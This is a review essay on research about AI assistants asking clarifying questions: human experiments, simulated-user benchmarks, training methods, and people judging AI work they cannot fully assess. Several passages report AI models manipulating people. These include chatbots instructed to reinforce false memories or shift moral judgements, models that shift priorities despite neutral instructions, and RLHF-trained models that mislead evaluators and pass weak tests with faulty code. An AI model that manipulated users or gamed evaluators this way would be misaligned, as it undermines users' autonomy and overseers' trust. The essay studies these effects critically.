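Li and colleagues chose three tasks in which people's judgements differ. Participants said which online articles they would like to read, when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of characters look like valid email addresses. After the five minutes, each participant judged new cases: 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 email addresses. GPT-4 read the conversation and estimated the probability that the participant would say yes to each case.

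Some participants answered open questions, such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why. Others answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoyed articles about health and wellness, and others judged examples that GPT-4 had made up, such as an article on fusion cuisine. The main comparison group had up to five minutes to describe their preferences in writing, without questions. In the article task, two more groups labelled real news articles, which a program picked either at random or for variety. The experiment had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each method in each task.

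The researchers scored GPT-4 on the probability it gave to the participant's actual judgement. For example, a prediction of an 80% chance that someone would like an article scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The researchers measured, minute by minute, how far this score rose above GPT-4's score with no information about the participant. A method that produced the same improvement sooner therefore did better.

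Open questions did significantly better than the alternatives for articles and email addresses, and about as well as written descriptions for the bread. Participants generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a description.

The result for email addresses is weaker than it sounds, because the written descriptions used for comparison made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information at all. Only the made-up examples were significantly better than no information. Part of the advantage of questions was speed. After the full five minutes they were still generally ahead, but not always significantly.

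The descriptions did badly partly because people left things out without realising it. Those who wrote about their taste in articles rated their coverage of the important points at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk but then accepted one ending in .edu, a gap that a question about .edu would have filled.

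The experiment shows that questions can help, but it is a poor guide to how much they help now. It used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed, and nothing in the participants' lives depended on their answers.

Some of the conversations also went wrong in ways that don't show up in the averages. After one person said they liked post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral, an open model that did about as well as GPT-4 when the researchers tried it on articles, asked about little else. More than ten turns later, the person asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral then asked whether they were interested in articles on how running builds resilience "or in real-world emergency preparedness".

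An answer can also mislead because the question was ambiguous. GPT-4 asked one participant whether an email address should contain a period after the @ sign. The participant said no, but later accepted "user@domain.edu". Li and colleagues treat the first answer as noise, but the participant may have meant that a period is optional. GPT-4 correctly predicted that the participant would accept the address, but the newer GPT-4o, given the same conversation, predicted that the participant would reject it.

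Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed people's judgements. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after a conversation with GPT-4 with the share who said yes after writing a description. The shares were generally close, and the researchers concluded that the questions had not shifted preferences.

This is reassuring about large shifts in one direction. But the check would miss a questioner that moved equal numbers of people towards yes and towards no, which could happen if it followed up whatever each person mentioned first. It would also miss small shifts on single cases. Only 30 people wrote descriptions of their taste in articles, so chance could easily move the share for one article by ten percentage points.

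### Questions people can't answer yet

People can't always answer a question about what they want. In *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), 25 people imagined they were shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person got one question about each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material. They could answer the question, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation.

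Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Participants needed help with different features, and gender was the only one that all 25 treated the same way, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of questions that need examples.

Saracay and colleagues argue that agents should help users form preferences as well as ask about them. That makes sense for a shopper who has never heard of a yoke panel. But the study counted a preference as formed if the participant typed any answer, and it didn't test whether different examples would have led to a different answer.

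A longer conversation doesn't necessarily help either. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model interviewed each participant for about an hour. It asked ten open questions, worded to invite stories instead of self-ratings, then three to five more about anything unclear, inconsistent or characteristic. The paper concludes that such interviews reveal a person's traits but not how the person makes decisions. For example, an assistant might learn that Ana is curious and cautious without learning whether she would give up €10,000 a year to work at the museum.

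### Less checking after a question

Even when people answer clarifying questions easily and accurately, the questions may affect how carefully they check the work that follows. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply straight away. Each person worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment and arranging a dinner for friends.

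Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. In one, the participant needed a smart lock. The instructions required installation within a week but did not specify whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves, which the assistant could ask about.

The assistant's reply had a paragraph on each part. Each participant saw one correct reply and two replies that each had one paragraph that broke a requirement. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that the participant could install themselves, as they had asked, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The researchers prepared all the paragraphs beforehand to control the errors. Participants could find an error by comparing the reply with the instructions, which stayed on the screen.

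The assistant asked about only two of the three parts, so the error could be on a part it had asked about or on the third. If it had asked who would install the lock, missing the lock's deadline counts as an error on a part it had asked about. Even then, the reply followed the participant's answer and broke only the separate deadline requirement.

People who had answered questions accepted 60% of all replies unchanged, compared with 46% for those who hadn't. They also spent less time reading each reply, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81, and less time deciding what to change. The table gives the results for correct and wrong replies. An asterisk marks a figure whose difference from the one to its left was not statistically significant.

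| What participants did | No questions | After questions | Error on a questioned topic | Error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% | – | – |
| Accepted a wrong reply unchanged | 39% | 52% | 60% | 43% |
| Left the wrong paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66%* | 72% | 59% |
| Named the error when asking for changes | 38% | 30%* | 23% | 37% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the error | 50% | 40%* | 37% | 43%* |

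(The last two columns split the "after questions" group's wrong replies by where the error was.)

Part of the rise in acceptance is the intended effect of clarifying questions. Without questions, the assistant picked one of two options at random for each part, so someone with firm tastes had a one in eight chance of getting all three parts as they liked. After two questions, the chance was one in two. People then had less reason to ask for changes, and requests based on taste fell from 19% of replies to 11%.

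This makes the result for wrong replies harder to interpret. Someone who would have sent back a reply because they disliked the lock might now accept the reply despite the late delivery, without being any worse at finding errors. More direct measures, such as how often people named the error, also got worse after questions, but not significantly.

Comparing errors on topics the assistant had asked about with errors on other topics gives better evidence that people checked less. In the group that answered questions, every wrong reply had exactly one paragraph that the assistant had picked at random, so complaints about taste should have been about equally common wherever the error was. Yet people accepted 60% of the replies with an error on a topic they had been asked about and 43% of the replies with an error elsewhere. They named errors elsewhere about as often as people who had answered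 no questions did, so the extra errors that got through were mainly on topics the assistant had asked about.

The experiment can't show why people accepted more errors on the topics they were asked about. Answering a question may make a topic feel settled, or people may check a paragraph less carefully because it matches the choice they have just made. Questions and personalised paragraphs always came together, as they usually do in real assistants. To separate the two effects, researchers could test an assistant that already knows the user's preference and follows it without asking. Zheng and colleagues add that people may read faster because the questions have made them familiar with the options, though this wouldn't explain why they accepted more errors.

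People who had answered questions opened the assistant's sources for 37% of replies, compared with 46% for the others, but the difference wasn't significant. They also didn't find the replies significantly more useful or easier to evaluate, and they trusted the assistant about as much in general. But they felt that it understood their needs better, and they felt less need to double-check. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the questions made the particular task seem more finished without changing what people thought of the assistant in general.

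In about a quarter of the cases where people later said they had noticed the error, they had still left the paragraph unchanged. Some may have noticed it and not bothered to fix it, and others may have missed it but claimed otherwise once the researchers explained what was wrong.

Nobody in the experiment was affected if a lock arrived late, so people might check more carefully when they are spending their own money. The main experiment also used only errors that broke a requirement, because in a pilot with 21 people, six found an error of that type and only one found an error of fact. It is unclear whether questions would make factual errors even harder to find.

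The harm from reduced checking depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes and how serious they are. In the flight example, asking the question gained 3. Suppose that one booking in ten breaks a requirement, that accepting such a booking loses the traveller 20, and that the question raises the chance of accepting it from 39% to 52%. The average loss from reduced checking is then 0.1 × 0.13 × 20 = 0.26, much less than the gain from asking. But if half of all bookings broke a requirement and accepting one lost the traveller 60, the average loss would be 0.5 × 0.13 × 60 = 3.9, and the traveller would do better without the question.

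### Questions written to mislead

Reduced checking does not change a person's preferences, but a model that questions people can also change what they believe or value, certainly when someone designs it to.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a falsehood. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

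One group answered these questions in an online form, and another answered them in a chat with a scripted program. A third group talked to a chatbot that used a language model, which the researchers had told to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot told them they were correct, added details about what the camera might have recorded, and praised their attention. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then answered more questions about what they remembered.

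| Group | False memories at once | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details. The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the form, so moving the questions into a chat made little difference. The language model's feedback made a larger difference. A week later, the group that used the language model still had the most false memories, although the gap between it and the control group had shrunk from 26 percentage points to 16.

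Chan and colleagues wrote the falsehoods into the questions and told the chatbot to confirm them, so their experiment shows how effective a misleading questioner can be, but not that language models ask misleading questions without being told to. It also tested memories that could be checked against a video, such as whether the robbers had a car, whereas no recording could show whether Ana prefers the museum. The result still matters for indirect questions. An assistant that asks Ana which of her past jobs she misses is relying on her memory of them, and could alter that memory by agreeing too eagerly with her answers.

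Deliberate manipulation also works on moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated a set of moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed. The shifts were large, at 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and even larger two weeks later, though people's views on punishment did not change. Participants didn't realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and found it no more convincing than the control.

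### Shifts that nobody intended

The control chatbot in that experiment had no instructions to persuade and changed nobody's judgements, but a model without such instructions may still influence people. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested a model instructed to stay neutral and found that people's priorities shifted anyway.

The researchers had 200 American adults write advice for strangers with real dilemmas. In one dilemma, much like Ana's, the stranger was deciding whether to accept a better-paid job in another city or stay in a city that he and his partner preferred. Before writing, 150 of the participants discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the model to help participants reason, but never to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50 participants instead read a fixed, AI-written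 summary of considerations already in the dilemma.

After writing their advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about what mattered to them. Rahman and colleagues calculated how much weight each person gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social values, such as tradition and caring for others. On a six-point scale, conversations with the models moved people towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than reading the summary did (about a third to a half of a standard deviation). All three models moved people in the same direction. The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

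Most of the shift came from people giving more weight to success and status. They did not report caring much less about others. How much they liked or trusted the model didn't predict how far they shifted, so a developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would probably have missed the effect.

A temporary shift can still matter, because Ana might accept a job during the conversation, before her priorities return to normal. But the experiment doesn't show that the shift affected anyone's decision. The researchers didn't score which option people recommended, and the participants were advising strangers, not choosing for themselves.

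It is also unclear which part of the conversation caused the shift, because the models raised and described considerations as well as asking questions. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the effect may come from thinking about the dilemma for longer. If so, "steering" would be a slightly misleading word for it, although it would be odd for more thought to move people so consistently towards their own success.

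*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports a similar effect on opinions. Talking aloud with language models shifted people's opinions even when the models had no instructions to persuade, while opinions in a control group stayed almost the same. The effect was larger among people who had initially disagreed with the model. Flattery alone would not produce this pattern, because a model that agreed with everyone would confirm their existing opinions.

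Suggested answers may also influence people. Many assistants offer a short list of replies under a clarifying question, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied a comparable case, an AI that suggested text while people wrote. The writers felt in control, but the more often the AI suggested a topic, the more often that topic appeared in their texts, even in the parts they wrote themselves. In one version of the experiment, "addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the AI's suggestions and appeared in 14.5% of the finished texts.

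A list of answers could narrow a traveller's thinking in the same way. If the assistant asks what matters most and offers "price", "travel time" and "airline", she may not think to mention that she can't get to an airport ninety minutes away. But she would have a stronger reason to object to a bad suggestion than someone choosing a topic to write about.

Assistants also have more opportunities to influence people than they used to. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed conversations with ChatGPT and found that the model increasingly suggested where the conversation should go next, and that more people followed its suggestions. Following a suggestion doesn't mean someone's preferences have changed, since the suggestion may just have been useful.

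These experiments give strong evidence that a chatbot can manipulate people when someone sets it up to do so, and moderate evidence that ordinary conversation with a model can shift priorities and opinions without anyone intending it. They leave open whether a model's routine clarifying questions change what people choose for themselves, because none of them isolates the wording of a clarifying question that a model wrote. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* did isolate wording, but researchers wrote the questions, and they hoped to change the answers. The experiments also don't show a model steering people because some requests are easier to satisfy, which is the danger in the formal models.

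### Neutral wording, open questions and later checks

The obvious remedy for steering is to word questions neutrally, and a language model might help with that. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), people compared survey questions with versions that a language model had revised, and found the revised version clearer in four out of five pairs. But a few said the term "in-depth" made one question biased. A revision can make a question clearer but less neutral, so developers would have to test for both clarity and neutrality.

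Telling a model to be neutral may not be enough. Rahman and colleagues told their model not to recommend anything or argue for any value, but people's priorities still shifted. Even a model that follows such instructions perfectly has to select which considerations to raise and how long to spend on each.

Open questions avoid some of this because they don't supply the answers. "What matters to you in a job?" suggests less to Ana than "Do you care more about salary or interest?" In GATE, Li and colleagues found that open questions also did well at predicting people's judgements, but their check for influence combined all three question types, so it doesn't show that open questions steer people less. An open question also doesn't much help someone who doesn't know what to say. Many of the sweater shoppers needed examples or explanations, which can also steer people.

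Rahman and colleagues suggest that a system could measure preferences before the conversation, through a separate procedure, or again later. For example, Ana could write down what she wants from a job before her assistant says anything about the offers, then compare this with her answer after the conversation. If her answer changed because she learned something, the later one is better. If she can't think of a reason for the change, she should probably wait a day before accepting either job.

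Reduced checking by users needs different remedies, because neutral questions could cause it just as easily. Zheng and colleagues propose that an assistant show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its reply rest on assumptions. It could also ask the user to compare the finished plan with her requirements, although this uses up some of the attention that the first questions were meant to save. They also propose that the assistant check its own work more carefully on the topics it has asked about, since users check those less. This looks like the best place to start, because it requires no extra effort from the user. Zheng and colleagues haven't tested any of these proposals.

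A direct test of steering would not be hard to run. Researchers could offer people a real choice, such as one of two gift cards, and have a model write a clarifying question about it. They could randomly vary which card appears first in the question, or whether the question includes suggested answers, and see whether people's choices change. A week later, they could offer everyone a free swap. If the question had led people to choose the card they wanted less, more of them should swap than in a group that chose without a question.

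## Benchmarks with simulated users

Experiments with people are slow, and researchers often can't tell whether an answer matched what someone really wanted. Most tests of how well AI agents ask questions therefore use a simulated user, a program that plays the principal and answers from a hidden goal. The test's designer chose the goal, so a computer can check whether the agent achieved it, even across thousands of conversations.

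Designers usually build these benchmarks from tasks with a known right answer. They remove or distort part of the instruction, let the agent question the simulated user, and compare the result with the original task. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, which was built this way from existing tests of online shopping and customer service.

In one of the shopping tasks, the goal is to buy black wide-leg jeans with a regular fit and tummy control, in size 3X-Large, for under $20. Fourteen purchases in the simulated shop meet all these requirements. A language model rewrote the request to ask for "options that fit my budget" without giving the limit. Twenty-five purchases match the rewritten request, and 11 of them cost too much.

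The benchmark covers eleven kinds of faults in requests, including missing details, mistakes, ambiguous words and irrelevant text that obscures the point. A language model may not produce the fault it was asked for, so two models independently identified what had changed, and a program checked the wording. The researchers then ran the original and altered versions of each task to confirm the effect. For example, removing a price limit should allow more purchases, and adding irrelevant text should change nothing. In total, 31% of the shopping requests and almost half of the customer-service requests failed these checks.

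### Limited patience and changing goals

Many earlier benchmarks assumed that every message states accurately and completely what the user wants, which Zhang and colleagues call the oracle communication assumption. Some benchmarks dropped this assumption for the opening request but kept the goal fixed. Others changed the goal partway through but told the agent about the change, which restored the assumption.

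In Drift-Bench++, the default user starts with 10 points of patience. Each question takes away 2 points, and each rejected proposal takes away 4. When the points run out, the agent must submit a final answer. An agent that never asks can make three attempts at the task, while one that asks three questions can make only two.

Fixed rules determine what the simulated user reveals. A relevant question normally produces one requirement, with a 10% chance of another that the agent didn't ask about. A language model only identifies the question's topic and words the reply.

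The goal can also change during the conversation. The shopper looking for black jeans might switch to grey, drop the size requirement or want a different product. Some changes depend on how much patience the shopper has left. Others can follow a question, such as one about colour that leads the shopper to reconsider it. The user doesn't announce the change, but later replies and the final check are based on the new goal.

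The table shows results for agents built on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with one fault in each request. Belief Graph tracks how uncertain the agent is about each part of the request, and BED-LLM picks the question whose answer it estimates will be most informative. Zhang and colleagues' own method, the Self-Evolving Playbook, keeps notes on what the user wants, checks proposals against them, and records which questions worked in earlier tasks.

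| Method | Shopping score | Shopping tasks where the agent learned every hidden requirement | Retail service tasks completed | Airline service tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 52.5% | – | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Free-form questions | 54.8% | 33.9% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Belief Graph | 45.6% | 14.2% | 62.3% | 51.1% |
| BED-LLM | 56.0% | 48.5% | 70.2% | 59.0% |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | 58.0% | 47.9% | 71.4% | 59.5% |

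Asking poor questions can be worse than asking none. In the shopping tasks, Belief Graph scored 7 points below the agent that asked nothing. On average, only 29% of its questions concerned something that was still hidden, so most of them used up patience and gained little.

Agents using the seven published questioning methods learned every hidden requirement in about 14% to 48% of the shopping tasks. This measure is strict, because an agent that discovers three of four requirements counts as failing. Agents also relied partly on guessing. On shopping tasks with something hidden, free-form questioning earned an average score of 50.6%, and 31.4 of those points came from tasks in which the agent never learned every hidden requirement.

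### Why asking helped more in customer service

Free-form questions added 2.3 points in shopping and 17.7 in retail service. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the consequences of a mistake, since a customer-service agent changes real entries in a database of orders. The scoring also contributes, because an agent that buys jeans in the wrong size earns partial credit, while one that gets a single detail of an exchange wrong fails the whole task. The two gains are therefore not directly comparable.

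The agent's questions were also better aimed in retail, where 59% of them concerned something still hidden, compared with 36% in shopping. But this can't be the main reason asking helped more in retail. When the researchers kept the users' goals fixed, the share was about 29% in both settings, and asking still added 13.5 points in retail and only 0.9 in shopping.

Another reason for the small gain in shopping is that each request had only one fault. With four faults, the agent that asked nothing scored 36.7% and the one that asked free-form questions scored 50.4%. The gap was largest in the airline tasks, where four faults reduced success without questions from 46.6% to 6.8%, while the agent that asked free-form questions still completed 46.5% of the tasks. These results support asking when an instruction is seriously defective, but guessing does almost as well when only one detail is missing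 and a close match is acceptable.

Changing goals caused a different failure. With free-form questions, retail success was 86.9% when goals stayed fixed and 67.6% when they could change. Zhang and colleagues found that in 72% of the failed retail tasks where the change had altered the right answer, the agent's final submission would have been correct for the old goal. In those cases, the agent had understood the customer at one point but hadn't checked whether its understanding was still correct.

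Asking questions still helped when the language model was stronger. Free-form questioning did better than asking no questions with all five models tested. With GPT-5.5, for example, the retail success rate was 48.9% without questions, 68.8% with free-form questions, and 79.6% with the Self-Evolving Playbook.

The type of simulated user made an even larger difference than the method of asking. Zhang and colleagues gave the agents users with different decision-making styles. An "avoidant" user has less patience than the default and refuses to answer half of the questions it could answer. A "dependent" user has more patience and reveals two requirements at a time. Agents using free-form questioning completed 41.3% of the retail tasks with avoidant users and 77.3% with dependent users, a gap of 36 points. With the default user, the best and worst published methods were only 8 points apart. A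 benchmark score therefore depends heavily on how forthcoming the designer made the user.

### Asking too little and misusing the answer

Models often stop asking too soon. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models on questions about maths, science and social situations. Each simulated user had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon or reassurance it should contain. The models had up to five turns to discover these preferences but asked only 1.42 questions on average.

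The researchers compared the answer each model wrote after questioning the user with a generic answer and with one the same model wrote after reading the user's full profile. In 29% of the 210 combinations of model and task, the answers written after questioning suited the users less well than the generic ones. Even the best combination closed only 40% of the gap between the generic and fully informed answers.

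Asking more questions tended to go with better results, but forcing models to ask more helped on social tasks and hurt on maths and science. Tailoring answers to the user also made models less accurate. They got 65.2% of the problems right when they gave generic answers, 61.8% when they had the user's profile, and 60.1% when they had to discover the user's preferences. Most of the loss therefore came from following the preferences rather than from the conversation needed to discover them. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so the average of 1.42 questions is a poor guide to how much current models ask.

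The preferences themselves are also somewhat doubtful, because language models decided which ones mattered to each simulated user. When three people checked a sample, the models' decisions matched the majority view only 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some answers may have lost marks for ignoring a preference that a real person in that situation wouldn't have had.

A model can learn when to ask for clarification and still give the wrong answer. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, measured the two abilities separately. They trained two small open models on conversations about financial tables, in which some of the users' questions were ambiguous. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when they should have. Afterwards, they did so 68% and 71% of the time, but when they asked, their final answers were right only 28% and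 18% of the time.

Su and Healey conclude that the main remaining problem is using the reply correctly. Their figures don't fully establish this, because the simulated user gave a helpful reply only if the model's question matched the one in the dataset. Any other question got the reply "irrelevant", even if it was a sensible one that a real user would have answered. A model could therefore fail by asking about the wrong thing, as Su and Healey acknowledge, or by miscalculating after getting a helpful reply. Counting only the conversations in which the model received a helpful reply would separate these errors.

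### How far training helps

Asking too few questions, asking about the wrong thing and misusing the reply are problems of skill, and two training methods from autumn 2026 reduce them considerably.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about missing details in requests for pictures. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a request. A simulated user had the full description and answered the model's questions but volunteered nothing. The model then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the hidden details it contained.

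When the model could ask one question for each hidden detail, training raised the share of these it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% on new photographs. When it couldn't ask any questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the improvement came from the conversation rather than better guessing. When the trained models had to decide when to stop asking, they usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

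The benefit carried over to people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants described photographs to the trained and untrained models and answered as many questions as they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained model and 4.9 from the untrained one, and finished each picture about a minute and a half sooner with the trained model. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but they increased the similarity of the descriptions and pictures to the original photograph about twice as much as the untrained model's did, by a standard measure.

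This is the best evidence here that practice with simulated users can teach an assistant to ask real people better questions. The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so the result applies to people who know what they want. But Pranav M R and colleagues note that people often delegate tasks when their preferences are uncertain or still changing.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to ask only when the answer was likely to improve the result. For example, a question about airlines doesn't help if both available flights are with the same airline.

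The training method takes one moment in a conversation and runs the agent forward from there several times. In some runs the agent has to ask a particular question, and in others it carries on as it otherwise would. The estimated value of the question is the difference between the average scores:

$$\hat{g}=\bar{U}_{\text{ask}}-\bar{U}_{\text{proceed}}$$

If runs with the question score 0.8 on average and runs without it score 0.5, the question is worth 0.3. The usual value-of-information calculation assumes that the agent will make the best use of the answer. This estimate depends on how the agent actually uses the answer, so a question is worth nothing if the agent ignores the reply. The value changes as the agent improves, and Huang and colleagues keep measuring it during training.

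On simulated travel tasks, the method raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 26.7% to 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best rival method. The gain was smaller in airline customer service, where success rose from 23.8% to 35.0% and the best rival reached 33.3%. On a set of requests with missing information, the trained agent gave the right final answer 48.4% of the time but cleared up every missing point in only 34.9% of cases.

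### What a definite goal leaves out

Simulated users impose a limit that better training can't remove. The designer gives the user a definite goal, so there is always a right answer for the agent to find. Such a test can measure how well an agent discovers a settled preference, but not how well it treats someone like Ana, who may have no preference between the bank and the museum until she decides.

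In Drift-Bench++, a question can prompt the simulated user to change goals, but only according to rules the designers set. After a question on a relevant topic, the default user has a 20% chance of reconsidering, and the dependent user an 80% chance. If the user reconsiders, the program picks a new goal at random from a prepared list. Zhang and colleagues made the choice random so that an agent couldn't push the user towards a particular goal. This keeps the test fair, but it also rules out the danger in the formal models, where an agent benefits by leading its principal to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

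The percentages don't come from observing people either. Zhang and colleagues describe the user settings as stress tests, not estimates of how common such users are. They did find misunderstandings and changes of goal in sessions from a deployed agent, which suggests the problems are realistic. But the benchmark can't show how often a question makes a real shopper reconsider.

Framing effects are also missing. The program that plays the shopper responds to the topic of a question, so "Which colour would you like?" and "You'd prefer black, wouldn't you?" should get the same answer. An agent that trains with users like this isn't penalized for asking leading questions, so training won't correct the habit if it develops. Designers could let a language model play the user more freely, so that wording influenced its answers, but they would then be measuring how suggestible the model is. They would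 need experiments with people to find out whether people respond the same way.

Simulated users also know the answer to every relevant question. The avoidant shopper may refuse to give it, but the rules require an answer if the agent asks about the same requirement twice in a row. Repeating a question wouldn't help someone who doesn't know what a yoke panel is, or the people in Saracay and colleagues' sweater study who needed to see examples before they could state a preference.

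The CLEAT training method also relies on a fixed goal. It scores the runs with and without a question against the same hidden goal. If a question about the museum changed what Ana wanted, the two runs would need different standards of success, and the difference between their scores would no longer measure the question's value. The method also has to return repeatedly to the same point in a conversation, which is easy with a simulated user but nearly impossible with a person. Huang and colleagues say its effectiveness with real users and changing goals has not yet been established.

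Designers could build a simulated Ana with a gap in her preferences. There would be no correct job to pick, so the success check would have to reward the assistant for noticing the gap and leaving the decision to her. This would usefully test whether assistants recognise incomplete preferences, but it couldn't show how many real people are like Ana, because the designers would decide how many simulated users have such gaps.

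## Studies of people judging work beyond their competence

A simulated user can answer every relevant question, but a real principal may not understand what the assistant is asking. Suppose Marta, who owns a bakery, asks an AI agent to build a website where customers can order cakes. The site will copy every order to a second server. It can either confirm an order at once and copy it a moment later, or wait for the copy before confirming. The agent asks Marta, "Would you like asynchronous or synchronous replication?"

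Marta would hate for her bakery to lose a wedding cake order, and she doesn't want customers to give up because the site is slow. But the question mentions neither concern, and she can't tell which design is more likely to lose an order, so her answer will be close to a guess.

Suppose the agent thinks design A suits Marta with probability 0.7, and that she picks the suitable design 60% of the time. She answers "B". Either A suits her and she picked wrongly, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, or B suits her and she picked correctly, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The probability that A suits her is now

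$$P(A\mid \text{"B"})=\frac{0.28}{0.28+0.18}\approx 0.61$$

A is still more likely, so the agent should build it. It would also have built A if she had said "A", so asking the question made no difference to what it built.

Let p be the agent's confidence in A and q the principal's accuracy. With two options and equal stakes, the answer "B" changes the agent's choice only if (1 − p)q is greater than p(1 − q), which simplifies to q > p. The agent then follows the answer and is right with probability q. Suppose the right design is worth 10, asking subtracts 1, and the agent is 70% confident in A. Asking is then worth 10q − 1 and guessing is worth 7, so Marta would have to be right 80% of the time for asking to match guessing. Marta won't be right that often, though a professional programmer might be.

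This threshold rises as agents improve, until at 90% confidence, as in the flight example, even an infallible answer only breaks even.

Unequal stakes can make an unreliable answer worth acting on. Suppose building A when B would suit Marta loses 10. If the agent doesn't ask, A is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and B is worth 3. If it does ask, it should switch to B when Marta says "B", even though she is right only 60% of the time. Following her answers is worth 4.8 on average, but the gain of 0.8 is still less than the value lost by asking.

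The calculation also assumes that Marta and the agent make mistakes independently. If the same misleading article had persuaded both of them that A was better, her agreement would add very little evidence for A.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports a similar pattern in fact-checking. People and an AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of several people 80.6% of the time, so replacing all the AI's verdicts with theirs would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using people's verdicts on those sentences alone raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain depended on identifying the cases where people did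 better and on having several people judge each sentence, whereas Marta's agent can consult only Marta.

### Two experiments from 2024

In most research on this problem, people judge an AI's work rather than answer its questions. The tasks are related because someone who can't tell a good program from a bad one can't usefully answer "Is this what you wanted?"

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval (RLHF) makes its mistakes harder to spot. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage, with the passage in front of them. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged work from before and after RLHF without knowing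 which was which.

Training the model made people approve more of its work, but the work was barely more accurate. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and they misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than they would have by guessing at random. For programs, the share of wrong work that people accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

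The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. They measured how often people accepted wrong work using only questions that both models had got wrong, and found that people put at least as much effort into judging the trained models' work. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from rewarding approval rather than from training in general. The researchers rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on tests like these. After training, some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

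The evaluators lacked time more than skill. Other people without a time limit had established the right answers in the reading task. The models were also small and are now long out of date. The experiment is still a warning about agents trained on their users' approval, which could learn to write options and explanations that people like Marta readily accept.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about a science-fiction story they couldn't read. Two copies of a language model that could read the story argued for different answers. The models could quote the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. People answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after talking to a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% with no help.

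Some judges could question the debaters between rounds, but this didn't improve their accuracy. The most common cause of the judges' mistakes was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, often because it had chosen poor quotes.

These judges lacked only access to the story's text, so they could understand a genuine quote from it once they saw one. But Marta might not understand a genuine quote from a database manual.

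### Restating the choice as its consequences

The agent could ask Marta a better question: "If the main server fails, would you rather risk losing the last few orders, or have every customer wait slightly longer?" She can answer this straight away. But she depends on the agent's description of the two designs, and she wouldn't notice if it left out, for example, that with design B the shop might stop taking orders whenever the second server fails.

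In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether people can check such a description. They showed 86 programmers short programs with postconditions, which are statements of what must be true of a program's result. A postcondition is a little like the restated question because it describes what the program achieves but not how.

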